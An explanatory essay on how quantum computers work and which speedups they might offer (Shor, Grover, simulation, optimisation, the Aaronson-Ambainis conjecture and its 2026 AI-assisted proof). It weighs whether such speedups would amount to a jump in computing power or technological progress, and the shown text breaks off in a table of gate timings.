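# Quantum computing as a possible jump in computing power, and what it would mean for forecasts of technological acceleration

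## What is a quantum computer, and what would count as a sudden jump?

A quantum computer stores and processes information in the quantum states of isolated physical systems, such as single trapped ions or superconducting circuits. All other computers, from phones to AI data centres, are classical computers. Around 1980 the mathematician Yuri Manin and the physicist Richard Feynman independently suggested that a quantum machine might efficiently simulate matter at the atomic scale. The computing resources a classical computer needs for this task grow exponentially with the size of the system. Interest widened in 1994, when Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, because much of the encryption on the internet relies on factoring being hard. By April 2025 governments had invested about $10 billion in the field, but the machines remain largely experimental.

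Some people expect a large quantum computer to break codes and also to make computing in general far more powerful, which would speed up AI and technology as a whole. To judge that expectation, we need to understand how the machine works and decide which kind of sudden gain we mean.

### Qubits, amplitudes and measurement

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for the outcome 0 and one for the outcome 1. Measuring the qubit gives an ordinary 0 or 1, and the original amplitudes are lost. The chance of each outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), so two contributions to the same outcome can either cancel or reinforce each other. This effect is called interference.

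Two qubits have four possible outcomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with its own amplitude. Suppose one of these outcomes is the answer to a problem. The machine has a circuit that can recognise the answer, but the operator does not know which outcome it is. In the table, the answer is 11.

| Stage | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Result of measuring now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | always 00 |
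| After spreading the amplitude evenly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | any outcome, 25% each |
| After the recognising circuit flips one sign | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | any outcome, 25% each |
| After mixing the four amplitudes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | always 11 |

The sign flip makes no visible difference by itself, because −1/2 and 1/2 have the same square. Interference happens in the mixing step, where each new amplitude is a sum of four contributions, all of size one quarter. For 00, 01 and 10, two contributions are positive and two are negative, so they add up to zero. For 11, all four are positive and add up to 1. The machine has found the answer with one use of the recognising circuit, where a classical computer checking candidates one at a time might need three. This is the smallest case of Grover's algorithm, a general search method. On longer lists, the machine has to repeat the flip and the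 mixing, and the number of repetitions is roughly the square root of the list's length.

With n qubits there are 2^n amplitudes, so each extra qubit doubles the number. Markidis (2024) points out in *What is Quantum Parallelism, Anyhow?* that 300 qubits have more amplitudes than there are particles in the universe. But measuring n qubits yields only n bits. If the amplitudes are spread evenly over all the answers, as in the second row of the table, those bits are a random answer, which the operator could have got by tossing coins. In *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, a 2021 column in Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats the idea that the machine tries all 2^n answers at once and reads out the best as the mistake from which most other popular misunderstandings follow. The algorithm's designer has to make the wrong answers cancel without knowing in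 advance which ones are wrong. For the largest speedups, people know how to do this only for problems with a special mathematical structure.

A theorem also shows that a large number of amplitudes is not enough for a quantum speedup. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 10* considers circuits made from just two operations. The Hadamard gate turns a definite 0 into an even combination of 0 and 1, and the controlled-NOT flips the second qubit if the first is 1. Together they can spread a state over all 2^n outcomes and entangle qubits, which means putting them in a joint state that can't be captured by describing each qubit separately. Yet a classical computer can simulate any such circuit efficiently. A quantum speedup therefore needs further operations, and an algorithm that uses them to produce helpful interference.

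### Errors and logical qubits

A physical qubit is one hardware element that holds a quantum bit. Errors occur when stray electric fields, heat and other contact with the surroundings disturb its amplitudes, a process called decoherence. To correct them, the machine encodes one logical qubit in the joint state of many physical qubits (dozens or even thousands, according to the Quanta Magazine column). It then repeatedly measures relations among neighbouring physical qubits to find where errors have probably occurred, without directly measuring the encoded amplitudes, which would destroy them.

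A classical computer then has to interpret the checks quickly. Rao, Trenev and colleagues (2026) state in *A Performance Model for Hybrid Quantum-Classical Workflows* that classical processing time plus communication time must not exceed the timescale that the physical device sets. Missing that deadline makes the computation incorrect, not just slower. A machine is fault-tolerant if it can run long computations reliably because it corrects errors faster than they build up.

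Adding physical qubits also adds places where errors can occur, so encoding helps only if the physical error rate is below a value called the error threshold. Above the threshold, a bigger code makes the logical qubit worse. Several groups proved independently in the 1990s that when the physical error rate is below the threshold, designers can in principle make the logical error rate as low as they like by using bigger codes.

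The distance of a code is the smallest number of physical errors that can alter the encoded information without triggering any check. A code of distance 3 can correct any single error, and the smallest such code uses five physical qubits. A code of distance 5 can correct any two errors. In the surface code, a widely studied design, the number of physical qubits per logical qubit is roughly twice the square of the distance. But if the physical error rate is a tenth of the threshold, each increase of two in the distance cuts the logical error rate about tenfold.

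### Quadratic and exponential speedups

A quantum computer's speed advantage over an ordinary computer depends on the problem and its size, so no single number can describe it. Computer scientists instead compare how the number of steps each computer needs grows as the problem gets larger.

With a quadratic speedup, a task that takes N classical steps takes about the square root of N quantum steps, so a trillion steps become about a million. With an exponential speedup, the number of classical steps grows exponentially with the problem size n, while the number of quantum steps grows only polynomially. Suppose the classical method takes 2^n steps and the quantum method n^2. At n = 4, both take 16 steps. At n = 50, the classical method takes about 10^15 steps and the quantum method 2,500.

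Two cautions apply even to differences this large. First, they are measured against the best known classical algorithm, and supposed quantum speedups have repeatedly disappeared when someone found a classical algorithm that performed about as well. Second, they are differences in the number of steps, not in time. A quantum step takes far longer than a classical one, so the quantum computer finishes first only on problems above a certain size, called the crossover point.

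### Three things people call a jump

A jump is a gain that arrives at once but would have taken several years at the previous rate of progress. Discussions of quantum computing shift between three kinds of gain. The first is a new ability on particular tasks, such as factoring a number or simulating a molecule that no computer could handle before. The second is an increase in general computing power per dollar, which would make almost every program cheaper to run, including those that train AI models. The third is a faster rate of technological progress, so that new materials, medicines and machines keep arriving sooner than they otherwise would.

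A new ability does not imply either of the wider gains. In *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023) ask whether quantum computing will only add new functions or also improve computing more broadly. They compare a quantum computer with a classical computer of similar cost, which is the right comparison for computing power per dollar. They find that quantum computers offer no benefit for many problems of small to moderate size, including ones that matter to typical businesses. The gains go to people with very large problems, or with the rare problems for which the quantum algorithm is vastly better.

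Older technologies show the same gap. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected cases of abrupt progress in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit weight of explosive by as much as roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They brought no clear gain in explosive energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. Penicillin gave doctors a new way to treat syphilis, but American deaths from the disease show no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate.

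Some abrupt advances have begun periods of faster progress. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress, and the record then began to rise by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. However, these figures each describe one technology, and the number of books produced doesn't measure how much printing accelerated everything else.

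A quantum breakthrough on particular tasks would make general computing much cheaper only if those tasks account for a large share of the computing people pay for. Cheaper computing would speed up technology only if research is limited more by computing than by experiments, factories or skilled people. A narrow ability could also affect the wider economy without making general computing cheaper, by removing an obstacle that holds back an entire field. Hopes for quantum simulation in chemistry rest mostly on that possibility, which would not show up in a measure of computing power per dollar.

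### Measuring a jump in years

How much a tenfold gain matters to a forecast depends on how fast the technology was already improving. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore converts gains into years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years.

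Computing usually improves by a percentage each year, which calls for logarithms. If a quantity multiplies by g every year, it multiplies by g^t in t years. Setting g^t equal to the sudden gain and solving for t gives

years of earlier progress = log(gain) / log(yearly growth factor).

The logarithm can be in any base. AI Impacts subtracts the time since the last measurement, so a long pause followed by a catch-up does not count as a jump.

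Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, a sudden tenfold gain equals log(10) / log(1.49), or about 5.8 years of growth. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66%, which corresponds to between 7.5 and 4.5 years. The choice of period matters even more. Growth was only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then rose to roughly a doubling each year as a new generation of chips took over. The same tenfold gain equals about 40 years of growth at the slower rate and 3.3 years at the faster one.

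Whether a gain counts as a sudden jump also depends on which quantity is measured. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance on AI benchmarks has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, because of better chips, better algorithms and competition. At that rate, a tenfold improvement equals 1 to 1.4 years of progress. Quantum computing would therefore need to deliver a much larger gain to stand out in AI than in a field where costs hardly change.

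AI Impacts counts an advance as a jump if it delivers at least ten years of progress at once, measured at the previous rate, and calls the jump large if it delivers more than a hundred years. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, so jumps are probably less common among trends in general. At 49% a year, ten years of progress is a gain of about 54 times.

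### When only part of the work speeds up

The gain in that formula has to be the gain in the whole quantity, and a quantum computer would speed up only some of the work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, connects the two. If a share s of the work becomes J times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/J).

A job that used to take one hour now takes 1 − s hours for the unchanged part and s/J hours for the accelerated part. If 10% of the work becomes instantaneous, the job takes 54 minutes, so it runs 1.11 times as fast. The table gives the overall speedup for other shares. The last column converts the instantaneous case into years at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, on the generous assumption that the quantum computer adds no cost.

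| Share of work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instantaneous | Years of progress, if instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.91 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 91 | 100 | 11.5 |

When a quantum computer speeds up only a small share of the work, the size of that speedup hardly matters. If a tenth of the work becomes instantaneous instead of 10 times faster, the overall speedup rises from 1.10 times to 1.11 times, which equals days of progress on this trend. To meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, over 98% of the work would have to become instantaneous.

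Some of what Amdahl's formula leaves out reduces the speedup further. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) notes that it ignores the time processors spend communicating, waiting for one another and fetching data from memory. Rao and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, Amazon and several American national laboratories, add communication time to the classical and quantum time in each cycle of a mixed computation. They find that communication makes little difference to the compute-intensive applications they studied, but that it could become the bottleneck as quantum processors get faster. Markidis adds that laws devised for classical parallel machines apply only partly to quantum ones, where data goes in and out serially and interference limits how much of the parallelism is usable.

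Amdahl's law holds the work fixed, but people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems, as the computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988. This is the most important omission, and it means the law can understate the benefit of quantum computing. A laboratory may spend only a tenth of its computing time on simulating molecules because the simulations it would most like to run are beyond a classical computer. If it had a machine that could run them, that tenth would be a poor guide to how much of its work would change.

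## Which problems could a quantum computer solve much faster?

Researchers expect quantum computers to be exponentially faster on two broad families of useful problems: those with a hidden repeating pattern, such as factoring, and the simulation of quantum systems, such as molecules. For a search through possibilities with no clue where to look, the speedup is only quadratic, and a proof rules out anything better. Researchers have not settled how much quantum computers would speed up optimisation tasks such as scheduling and routing.

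### How Shor's algorithm factors a number

Shor's algorithm factors a number N indirectly, using the remainders left when the powers of another number a are divided by N. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders of 7, 7^2, 7^3 and 7^4 are 7, 4, 13 and 1. The sequence then repeats, so its period is 4.

School algebra turns the period into factors. Because 7^4 leaves the remainder 1, 15 divides 7^4 − 1, which equals (7^2 − 1) × (7^2 + 1), or 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each shares a prime factor with 15. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. Euclid's method finds such divisors quickly even for huge numbers. If the period is odd, or if one of the two brackets is a multiple of N, the method fails and the operator tries another a. When N is the product of two different odd primes, at least half of the choices work.

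The sequence for 15 is short enough to write out by hand, but for the 2,048-bit numbers used in encryption the period can have hundreds of digits. A quantum computer looks for the period using two groups of qubits. In the example with 15, it spreads the first group evenly over the numbers x from 0 to 15, and a circuit writes the remainder when 7^x is divided by 15 into the second group. If the operator measures the second group and gets 4, the first group keeps amplitude only on the values of x that produce a 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14.

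The gap between those values is the period, but measuring the first group now would give only one of them at random. The next run would probably produce a different remainder and therefore a different set of values, such as 1, 5, 9 and 13, so comparing readings across runs would reveal nothing about the gap.

So the machine first applies a mixing step, the quantum Fourier transform. Each amplitude can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. To get the new amplitude for an outcome y, the transform turns the arrow for each old value x by x × y / 16 of a full circle, then adds the turned arrows together. The surviving values of x are 4 apart, so each arrow is turned y/4 of a circle further than the one before.

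| Outcome y | Extra turn from one arrow to the next | Sum of the four arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | none, or whole circles | all point the same way and reinforce |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | a quarter circle | cancel |
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | half a circle | cancel |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | three quarters of a circle | cancel |

Starting from 1, 5, 9 and 13 instead would turn all four arrows by the same angle, so the same outcomes would survive. The possible outcomes therefore depend on the period and not on the random offset. Measuring now gives 0, 4, 8 or 12 with equal probability. Dividing by 16 turns 4 and 12 into 1/4 and 3/4, whose denominator is the period. An 8 gives 1/2, which suggests a period of 2, but a quick check rules that out. A 0 gives no information. After either an 8 or a 0, the operator runs the machine again.

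For larger numbers, the period rarely divides the range of x exactly, so the peaks are slightly blurred, but a standard method for approximating fractions still recovers the denominator. The Fourier transform acts on 2^n amplitudes with only about n^2/2 operations, and the number of steps in the whole algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits. For the number field sieve, the best known classical method for large numbers, the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, although people usually call the gap between the two methods exponential. A variant of Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve encryption.

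### Simulating quantum systems

A group of n electron spins, each of which can point up or down, has 2^n amplitudes, just as n qubits do. For 50 spins, a classical computer that tracks every amplitude has to store about 10^15 complex numbers, while a quantum computer can represent the spins with 50 qubits.

A quantum computer simulates the spins over time in small steps. In most physical systems, the energy is a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles, and the computer can reproduce the effect of each term with a handful of operations. It applies the terms one after another, each for a short time, and repeats the round many times. The result is approximate because the order of the terms matters in quantum mechanics, but in the simplest version of the method, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the error. The number of operations grows polynomially with the number of particles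 and the length of time simulated.

There is good reason to doubt that a classical computer could efficiently simulate every quantum system. Any quantum computation can be recast as the evolution of some physical system, so a classical method that efficiently simulated all quantum systems could also run Shor's algorithm efficiently, which would make factoring easy.

However, that argument concerns the hardest cases, and the systems scientists care about may be easier. The Fermi-Hubbard model is a simplified picture of electrons that hop around a grid and repel each other when they meet. In July 2026 Aaronson wrote that classical computers can simulate the one-dimensional version fairly easily, but that in two dimensions the best estimates of some quantities now apparently come from quantum computers. In a later post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026), he considered it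 settled that quantum advantage is real, barring a surprise in complexity theory, but left open whether it is useful.

Chemists often want to find a molecule's lowest-energy state, which is harder than simulating how the molecule changes over time. A quantum computer can measure the energy efficiently if it is given a starting state that already resembles the right one, but finding such a state can be hard even for a quantum computer. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* raises the possibility that specialised AI models could solve some of these problems on ordinary hardware, and suggests that they may be limited by a lack of training data, which a quantum computer could generate.

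### Searching with no clues

When Grover's algorithm searches N candidates for a single answer, the answer's amplitude starts at 1/√N. Each round flips the sign of that amplitude and then mixes all the amplitudes, which at first adds about 2/√N to the answer's. After k rounds the amplitude is about 2k/√N, and the chance of measuring the answer is its square, 4k^2/N. A classical computer that checks k candidates has only a k/N chance of finding the answer. For a million candidates, Grover's algorithm needs about 785 rounds, while a classical search needs about 500,000 checks on average. Extra rounds shrink the amplitude again, so the operator has to stop at the right moment.

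Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better. Suppose an algorithm that looks at the list T times is first run on a list that contains no answer. At each look, the machine's amplitude is spread over the N places in the list, and the squared amplitudes add up to at most 1. Over all T looks they add up to at most T, so at least one place receives no more than T/N in total.

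If the answer is now put in that place, each look can change the machine's state by at most twice the amplitude on that place. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that these amplitudes add up to at most T/√N over all T looks. With a million candidates and 100 looks, for example, they add up to at most 0.1. If T is much smaller than √N, the final state is almost the same as for the list with no answer, so a measurement will give almost the same results. The proof makes no assumption about how the algorithm works.

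This matters most for NP-complete problems, a large class of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Trying all settings of 100 switches takes about 10^30 steps. Grover's algorithm reduces that to about 10^15, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of switches. The proof does not rule out a better quantum method that exploits the details of a particular puzzle, but decades of effort have not produced one. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that NP-complete problems and the lattice problems behind newer encryption seem to be hard for both quantum and classical algorithms.

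### Optimisation

A delivery-scheduling problem has more structure than a featureless list, but nobody has found a hidden period in it. Quantum algorithms for such problems usually aim for a good solution instead of the best one, so the result of any comparison depends heavily on the choice of classical algorithm.

The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm, which Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann proposed in 2014, alternates two operations. One rotates the amplitude of each candidate solution by an angle that depends on the candidate's quality, and the other mixes the amplitudes. A classical computer adjusts the settings until measurements tend to produce good solutions. Later that year the three researchers applied the algorithm to a problem in which each equation links three bits and each bit appears in at most D equations. Random guessing satisfies half of the equations.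 Their algorithm was guaranteed to beat that by a margin that shrank as D^(−3/4), which was better than any classical guarantee known at the time. Within months, a group including Boaz Barak and Ryan O'Donnell found a classical algorithm whose guaranteed margin shrank only as D^(−1/2), which is better for large D.

Ruslan Shaydulin and colleagues published a more favourable result in 2024 for the problem of finding a sequence of N plus and minus signs that resembles shifted copies of itself as little as possible. They simulated the quantum algorithm without noise, on up to 40 qubits, and combined its measured performance with a version of Grover's search. The estimated running time grew as about 1.21^N, compared with 1.34^N for the best classical heuristic. Even if that trend continues at larger sizes, which nobody has proved, the speedup would be less than quadratic.

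The case for an exponential speedup is stronger for Decoded Quantum Interferometry, which Stephen Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. This algorithm prepares a quantum state in which better candidate solutions have larger amplitudes, so measuring the state tends to give a good one. It builds the state by using the quantum Fourier transform to convert the optimisation problem into one of decoding, or removing errors from a garbled message. The solutions improve with the quality of the available decoder.

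In the main example from Jordan and colleagues, the task is to find a polynomial that passes through as many permitted points as possible. About half of the values are permitted at each position, and the polynomial has one adjustable coefficient for every ten positions. A classical algorithm can choose the coefficients to hit permitted values at a tenth of the positions and will hit them at about half of the rest by chance, for a total of about 55%. Decoded Quantum Interferometry reaches about 72%, and Jordan and colleagues knew of no efficient classical algorithm that could match it. This problem has a clean algebraic structure, for which an excellent decoder exists. On a family of less structured problems, their method beat simulated annealing, a general-purpose classical technique, but lost to classical algorithms tailored to those problems.

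### What is proved and what is believed

The speedups for factoring, simulation and the polynomial puzzle are measured against the best known classical algorithms. Nobody has proved that there is a problem that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time and a classical computer cannot.

Such a proof would also have to show that some problems that need only a modest amount of memory take more than polynomial time, which theorists have failed to prove for decades. The proof would have to show this because a classical computer can reproduce any quantum computation with little memory, by adding up the contributions to each outcome one at a time, although this takes exponentially long. According to a Quanta Magazine article on a related question about quantum proofs, a comprehensive result is out of reach without a revolution in complexity theory.

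That revolution may have started on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers, has no efficient formula-like circuits made of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists have regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The result applies to circuits that add and multiply entire numbers, not to computers that can manipulate individual bits, so it does not settle whether quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones. But assuming that question will stay open for long is now less safe.

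Most of what people can prove today about quantum speedups comes from the query model, which counts how often an algorithm queries its input and ignores all other work. The bound on Grover's search is a result in this model, and so is a much larger speedup for a problem that Daniel Simon devised in the 1990s. In Simon's problem, a function takes strings of n bits and produces each of its values for exactly two strings. The two strings in every such pair differ by the same hidden pattern of flipped bits, and the task is to find that pattern. A classical algorithm gets almost no information about the pattern until two of its queries return the same value. After k queries it has compared fewer than k^2/2 pairs of strings, and each pair tests only one of almost 2^n candidate patterns.

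| Problem | Classical looks | Quantum looks |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's problem, n-bit strings | about 2^(n/2) | about n |
| Forrelation, two lists of N signs | at least about √N / log N | 1 |
| Searching N items | about N | about √N |

For 100-bit strings, solving Simon's problem takes about 10^15 queries on a classical computer and roughly 100 on a quantum computer. Forrelation, which Aaronson introduced in 2009, is the problem of deciding whether one list is correlated with the Fourier transform of another.

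A proof in the query model assumes that an algorithm can only look up values, but in real problems it can also use information about how those values are produced. In Shor's algorithm, the sequence comes from a formula, such as the remainder when 7^x is divided by 15. A classical algorithm might exploit that formula without looking up the values one by one, and the proof does not rule this out.

### Why large speedups need structure

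Simon's problem and period finding are defined only for inputs with a particular pattern, which very few inputs have. For example, only 16 of the 65,536 sixteen-bit strings repeat every four bits. Computer scientists call such a restriction a promise. Without a promise, a yes-or-no question must have an answer for every possible input. Robert Beals and four colleagues proved in the 1990s that the number of classical queries needed to answer such a question is at most a polynomial in the number of quantum queries, which rules out an exponential speedup in the query model.

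That left open the cases between all inputs and almost none, such as when the promise holds for one input in ten or an algorithm only has to succeed on most inputs. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis expected exponential speedups to disappear in these cases too, and they reduced the question to a conjecture about polynomials that involves no quantum mechanics.

Beals and his colleagues also showed that if a quantum algorithm looks at its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. Since the polynomial gives a probability, its value is between 0 and 1 for every input.

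The influence of a bit is the average, over all inputs, of the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. The variance is the polynomial's average squared distance from its mean. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is that any polynomial of degree d that stays between 0 and 1 on all inputs, and has variance at least ε, has a bit whose influence is at least (ε/d)^C, where C is a fixed constant. If so, a low-degree polynomial whose output varies noticeably must have at least one bit with noticeable influence, however many input bits there are.

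Majority voting shows why the claim must take the polynomial's degree into account. One vote among 101 random votes changes the result only if the other 100 split evenly, which has a probability of about 8%. With 10,001 votes, the probability is 0.8%. As the number of votes grows, each vote's influence shrinks towards zero while the variance of the result stays at 1/4. This is not a counterexample, because the degree of the majority polynomial grows too.

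If the conjecture is true, a classical algorithm can imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats this with the remaining polynomial until it is nearly constant. That constant is close to the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes. The process ends quickly on most inputs because the influences of all the bits initially add up to at most 2T, and each read lowers the expected remaining total by the influence of the bit just read. If every such bit has an influence of at least w, the algorithm makes at most 2T/w reads on average.

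### A withdrawn proof and a new one

Before 2026 the best general result guaranteed only an influence that shrank exponentially with the degree, far too weak for this argument. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein claimed a full proof of the conjecture in *Quantum speedups need structure*. Before studying it closely, Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it covered all the earlier results he thought a proof would have to cover. The proof turned out to be wrong, and Keller and Klein withdrew it.

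On 6 November 2026, Physical Superintelligence, a start-up that builds tools for physics research, announced a new proof. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) credits the mathematics to AI. Turturean chose the problem and built a system in which many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model searched the literature, proposed ideas and supervised one another. The manuscript doesn't name the model, but UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, citing TechCrunch, identifies it as Claude Fable 5.2. The system produced its first complete proof on the third day of the run, with C = 22 in the formula above, and later improved this to C = 7.

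The proof uses certificates. For a yes-or-no function, a certificate is a set of input bits whose values settle the answer. Every certificate for yes must disagree with every certificate for no on at least one bit, because otherwise a single input could contain both. So if all certificates are small, some bits must appear in many of these disagreements. The hard part is showing that some bit is then influential. Turturean does this with the determinant of a large matrix, using certificates that can give bits fractional weights.

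Agarwal and Ben-David proved earlier that, for a yes-or-no function of degree d, the total weight needed for certificates grows no faster than d^2. To extend this from yes-or-no functions to probabilities, Turturean cuts the polynomial at every possible threshold, producing a yes-or-no function each time, and combines the results.

This means the classical imitation needs at most (4T)^8 / (ε^14 δ^8) looks, where ε is now the permitted error in the probability and δ is the share of inputs on which the imitation may fail. With T = 10 quantum looks and both tolerances at 10%, the limit is about 7 × 10^34, so the result doesn't provide a practical method. It matters because the limit grows only polynomially with the number of quantum looks. Doubling that number multiplies the limit by 256, however long the input is.

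After the 2019 episode, the checking matters as much as the proof. Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal mathematical argument, accepted the main theorem. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports, citing the project's own documentation, that two independent implementations of Lean repeated the check, but that a human still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. One of the checked theorems also depends on a result by other researchers that nobody had formalised, according to the same documentation. The manuscript had not been peer reviewed at that time.

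Specialists have since examined the argument. Blanc and colleagues, at MIT and Stanford, received the proof from Turturean and wrote a shorter exposition, dated 10 November, with help from Anthropic's public models. They do not intend to submit it to a journal. On the same day, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) gave a different derivation in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had worked towards the conjecture for four months with ChatGPT's help but lacked one ingredient, which they took from Turturean and reproved in a simpler special case. According to UA.News, Aaronson does not fully understand the proof but considers it correct. An error in the central argument now looks unlikely, though these checks do not replace refereeing.

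### Random data, search problems and running time

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that the proof rules out a class of quantum speedups that most experts already thought impossible. It does not undermine quantum advantage or change how anyone builds quantum computers. Shor's algorithm is unaffected because the theorem allows the classical simulation to fail on a small share of inputs, and the periodic inputs that Shor's algorithm relies on are a tiny minority.

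The theorem concerns random inputs, originally those in which each bit is a fair coin toss. Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* that the conjecture is equivalent to versions with biased coins or a fixed proportion of ones, so those cases now follow too. But data such as a company's sales records or a protein's structure is not random in any of these senses, and the theorem gives no way to tell whether a quantum algorithm could exploit the patterns in it. The theorem does show that having a lot of data is not enough to make a quantum computer exponentially better at answering yes-or-no questions about arbitrary data.

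Counting looks also leaves out the computation done between them. The classical imitation has to find the most influential bit at every step, which could take exponentially long even when the number of looks is small. So the theorem does not show that classical computers can match quantum ones in running time, even on random inputs. Theorists have asked whether quantum computers would be provably faster if both kinds of machine could consult a huge random table. Blanc and colleagues show that a proof of this, even for typical inputs, would also prove that quantum computers are faster at some problems without the table. Whether they are is a hard open question.

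The new theorem has to be restricted to yes-or-no questions, because the corresponding statement is false for search problems, where the output is a whole solution. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem on a random table that a quantum algorithm solves with polynomially many looks at the table, while every classical algorithm needs exponentially many. The problem's structure lies in the error-correcting code that defines a valid solution, and the data can be completely random. Jordan and colleagues showed that this problem is a special case of those their Decoded Quantum Interferometry algorithm solves. An optimiser also has to output a whole solution, so the theorem does not rule out exponential speedups in optimisation.

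## When does a speedup on paper save time in practice?

A quantum computer finishes first only if it saves enough steps to make up for the extra time each step takes. An exponential speedup achieves this on fairly small problems, but a quadratic speedup often does so only on computations that run for years. One reason is that a single error-corrected logic operation takes as long as several hundred thousand clock cycles on an ordinary processor. The other is that a classical computer can usually divide the work among many processors.

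### Why a fault-tolerant operation is slow

In each round of error correction, the machine measures its error checks once, and a classical computer interprets, or decodes, the results. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020), a study by Google's quantum computing group, estimates that a round should take about a microsecond on superconducting hardware. Because the measurements can be wrong, a logical operation in the surface code usually takes about as many rounds as the code distance.

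Some operations require far more resources than that. The Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates are Clifford gates, which need fairly few resources in the surface code. But Clifford gates alone are not enough for a quantum speedup. Designers often add the Toffoli gate, which flips a third qubit if the first two are both 1. They use it to build ordinary logic, such as addition and comparison.

The surface code has no direct way to apply a Toffoli gate to encoded qubits. The machine has to prepare a "magic state" separately and use it up to perform the gate. Newly made magic states contain too many errors, so a region of the machine called a factory uses a process called distillation, which tests several poor copies and produces fewer, better ones.

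In the design Babbush and colleagues analysed, each Toffoli gate takes 5.5 rounds per unit of code distance. They assumed a distance of 30, which is enough for billions of gates if about one physical operation in a thousand fails. A Toffoli gate then takes about 170 microseconds (5.5 × 30). A few transistors do comparable work in well under a nanosecond.

Building more factories makes the machine faster but uses more qubits. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026) cites Daniel Litinski's example of a computation with 100 logical qubits and 100 million non-Clifford gates. It takes about four hours on 55,000 physical qubits, 22 minutes on 120,000, and one second on 330 million. Even unlimited qubits would not remove the delay entirely, because the next operation often depends on the result of an earlier measurement.

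### How the clock speeds compare

A classical processor running at 5 GHz completes a clock cycle in 0.2 nanoseconds. A physical two-qubit gate takes 12 nanoseconds on superconducting circuits, 250 nanoseconds on neutral atoms and 600 microseconds on trapped ions, according to *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues, 2025).

Neutral atoms are slower than their gate times suggest, because moving the atoms and reading them out takes much longer than the gate. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), a study of the quantum threat to cryptocurrencies, groups them with trapped ions as slow-clock machines. For ions, Babbush and colleagues assumed 10,000 error-correction rounds a second, a target they describe as ambitious but attainable. At that rate, a Toffoli gate takes about 17 milliseconds, a hundred times longer than on superconducting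 hardware. But ions can be linked over longer distances, which may allow more efficient error-correcting codes.

These delays matter even for exponential speedups. The *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that quantum computers will become broadly useful, in areas such as chemistry and codebreaking, when they can run programs of between a billion and a trillion operations. The table shows how long such programs would take if every operation were a Toffoli gate and the machine performed them one at a time. Real programs would take less time because they include faster operations and can run some in parallel.

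| Hardware | One Toffoli gate | A billion gates | A trillion gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | 170 microseconds | 2 days | 5.4 years |
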